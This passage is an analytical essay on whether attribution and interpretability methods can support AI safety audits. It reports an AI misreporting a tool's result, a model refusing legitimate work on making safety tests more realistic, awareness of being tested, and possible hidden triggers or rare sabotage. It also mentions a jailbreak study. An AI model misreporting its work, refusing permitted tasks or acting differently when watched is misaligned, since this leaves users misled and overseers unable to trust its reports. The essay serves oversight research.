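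That objection no longer applies once a failure has occurred, because the inspector then has the input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released in February 2026, gives an example. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one case, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. A first analysis found active features related to deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

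An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had computed the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, a feature for "ends in 91" from this earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. Features for deception and mistakes were active on the words after the false report, but this activity can't have caused the report because the model had already written it. Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy only afterwards.

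If the model had planned to mislead the user, developers would worry about its behaviour in many other settings. If instead two sources of information compete and the wrong one wins, they can address the problem by training the model to report tool results accurately. The evidence for this second explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic describes no intervention on the features in the graph. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make the model report 492. The model should also faithfully report the tool's wrong answer on a problem too hard for it to solve while reading, which can be tested without access to the model's internals.

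In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a system that works out what the features in an attribution graph represent, which people usually do by hand. The system uses gradients to record what affects each feature and what each feature affects, groups features with similar profiles, and has a language model describe each group. They used it to study a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small language model, to give harmful advice. They found groups of features that were responsible for the failure and could be used to steer the model. Because steering is an intervention on the model, this is stronger evidence than a graph alone, but people had already found the jailbreak that the system was explaining.

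### Is interpretability worth the investment?

Attribution is part of interpretability, the wider effort to understand how models work, and researchers disagree about how much that effort can contribute to safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits, but they also criticise saliency maps.

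Their central argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out most of an advanced model's behaviour. The file that defines such a model can take up terabytes, while a person can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph. That explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to a poor record. For example, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

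The compression argument is much stronger against some uses of attribution than others. Explaining why a model reported 491 doesn't require describing the rest of the model. But the claim that a model has no dangerous dependence is about all its unusual cases, which a short explanation can't cover.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of saliency maps is weaker, because it rests on a finding that holds for only some methods. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation barely change when researchers randomize a model's weights, but this isn't true of the input gradient or Grad-CAM. They also date the finding to 2020, although Adebayo and colleagues first published it in 2018. The false alarms that Clark and colleagues measured would have been better evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend some study of a model's internals, namely looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and using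 them to change the model's behaviour. In practice, this is close to steering with features, although it doesn't require an explanation of each feature.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher who later worked on *Matryoshka Attribution*, defends the field. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. Potts also rejects the idea that interpretability never improves anything, citing among other examples an attribution method that Zeiler and Fergus developed in 2013 and used to find the best image classifier of the time.

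That was a gain in accuracy, though, and on safety Potts concedes most of the point. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, people discovered this from its behaviour, found the causes without studying circuits or activations, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Potts wrote in August 2025 that there was still no success story. Potts thinks someone responsible for assessing a model's risks should rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, with interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests stop working.

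The cases from 2026 narrow this gap a little. Anthropic now uses attribution graphs when it investigates a model before release, and *ADAG* traces a safety failure to features that can change it. But behavioural testing found the false tool report first, and the jailbreak was known in advance. Neither case shows attribution preventing a failure that other methods would have missed. Potts's advice therefore still seems a reasonable guide to spending. It also fits one part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, that funding should depend on results.

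### Claims that a model does not rely on something

Regulators and developers often need to show that something does not affect a model's output, for example that the model ignores nationality when it assesses loans, or that it has no hidden trigger. A low attribution score does not establish this, because the mathematical results show that a feature can have a score of zero and still affect the output. In language models, attribution can miss a dependence in further ways.

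Researchers usually simplify an attribution graph by removing its weakest parts. If they drop every feature that contributes less than 1% of the effect, they may lose 400 features that contribute 0.1% each and together account for 40% of it. They can report the share of the effect they dropped, but a small share doesn't prove that the dropped features were unimportant, because large positive and negative contributions may cancel out.

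Autoencoders can also lose a model's dependence on a trigger before anyone calculates an attribution score. In the experiment that imitated a blind audit, Antoun and colleagues rebuilt one layer's activity from the features their autoencoders had found. In the runs whose features were best at switching the language, this step alone reduced the share of triggered prompts with French responses to 16% and the share with German responses to zero. An auditor who examined only those features would have been studying a version of the model in which the trigger hardly worked.

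In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic makes a modest argument from the absence of certain features. The model had refused to help make safety tests more realistic, on the odd grounds that doing so would defeat safety evaluations. Anthropic worried that this reason was a cover story, so it looked for features related to concealment, deception or false excuses. The only such features active when the model gave its reason were already active while it was reading the request. Anthropic concluded that the model really did see the request as harmful.

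That exception weakens the argument. If a deception feature is already active because the request involves deceiving another model, its activity can't show whether the model itself is being deceptive. But such features did become active around at least one false statement, in the case of the false tool report, so their inactivity elsewhere is some evidence against deception. To find out how strong that evidence is, Anthropic could collect refusals in which a model is known to have given a false reason and count how often the features are active. The existing evidence may be good enough to explain one refusal, but it would be far too weak to show that a model never gives false reasons.

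A related problem affects the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An AI investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity during tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 1 meant that the readouts showed no sign of awareness, and 6 or more meant that they linked it to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, but the card gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a link in a readout doesn't measure the size of that change. How strongly a score of 1 suggests that the model was unaware depends on how often the readouts miss awareness.

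### What an audit would need

An audit should begin with a claim precise enough to be shown false. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is a useful example because it specifies a set of interventions and a tolerance. It also requires interventions that training has prepared the model for. When researchers edit an internal feature, they should keep its activity within the range that occurs naturally. Otherwise, they may learn only how the model behaves when the edit has disrupted it.

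For the loan model, the claim might be that replacing one nationality with another changes the probability of approval by at most one percentage point on applications like those the bank receives. An auditor can test this without attribution. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications all stay within the limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would exceed it. In general, if n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

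This rule applies only to the population from which the auditor draws the tests. Ruling out rare behaviour also takes many tests, about three million without a failure for a rate of one in a million. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, no number of tests drawn from such text would find it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 4.6 before its release, found no attempts to sabotage research, but it warned that a model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely or wait for a trigger. Attribution would be valuable if it could find such behaviour more efficiently than random tests, but we cannot assume that it does.

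Developers could measure how often inspectors miss hidden behaviours by planting some in copies of a model and mixing these with clean copies, without telling the inspectors which is which. An audit needs this miss rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden trigger, and inspectors wrongly suspect 5% of clean models. The table shows how likely a trigger still is after the inspectors report finding nothing.

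| Share of real triggers that inspectors miss | Chance of a trigger after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the inspectors raise suspicions about models with triggers no more often than about clean ones, so their report shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether a model has a trigger. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, developers would need the inspectors to catch 59 out of 59 models with planted triggers. Even then, the result would apply only to triggers similar to the planted ones. Antoun and colleagues think their distinction between detecting a behaviour and controlling it will carry over to other triggers, but they don't expect the particular layers and features to be the same.

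The auditor also needs enough access to run interventions directly. Whoever controls a model can make its attributions misleading, so an outside auditor can't treat attributions from the developer as independent evidence.

No single method is likely to be enough to support the broadest claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misaligned aims that are unknown to the company and affect the models' behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained the models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Attribution could contribute to that assessment. The report deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more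 harmful than Anthropic expects. An attribution calculated outside those contexts may well show no sign of such misalignment.
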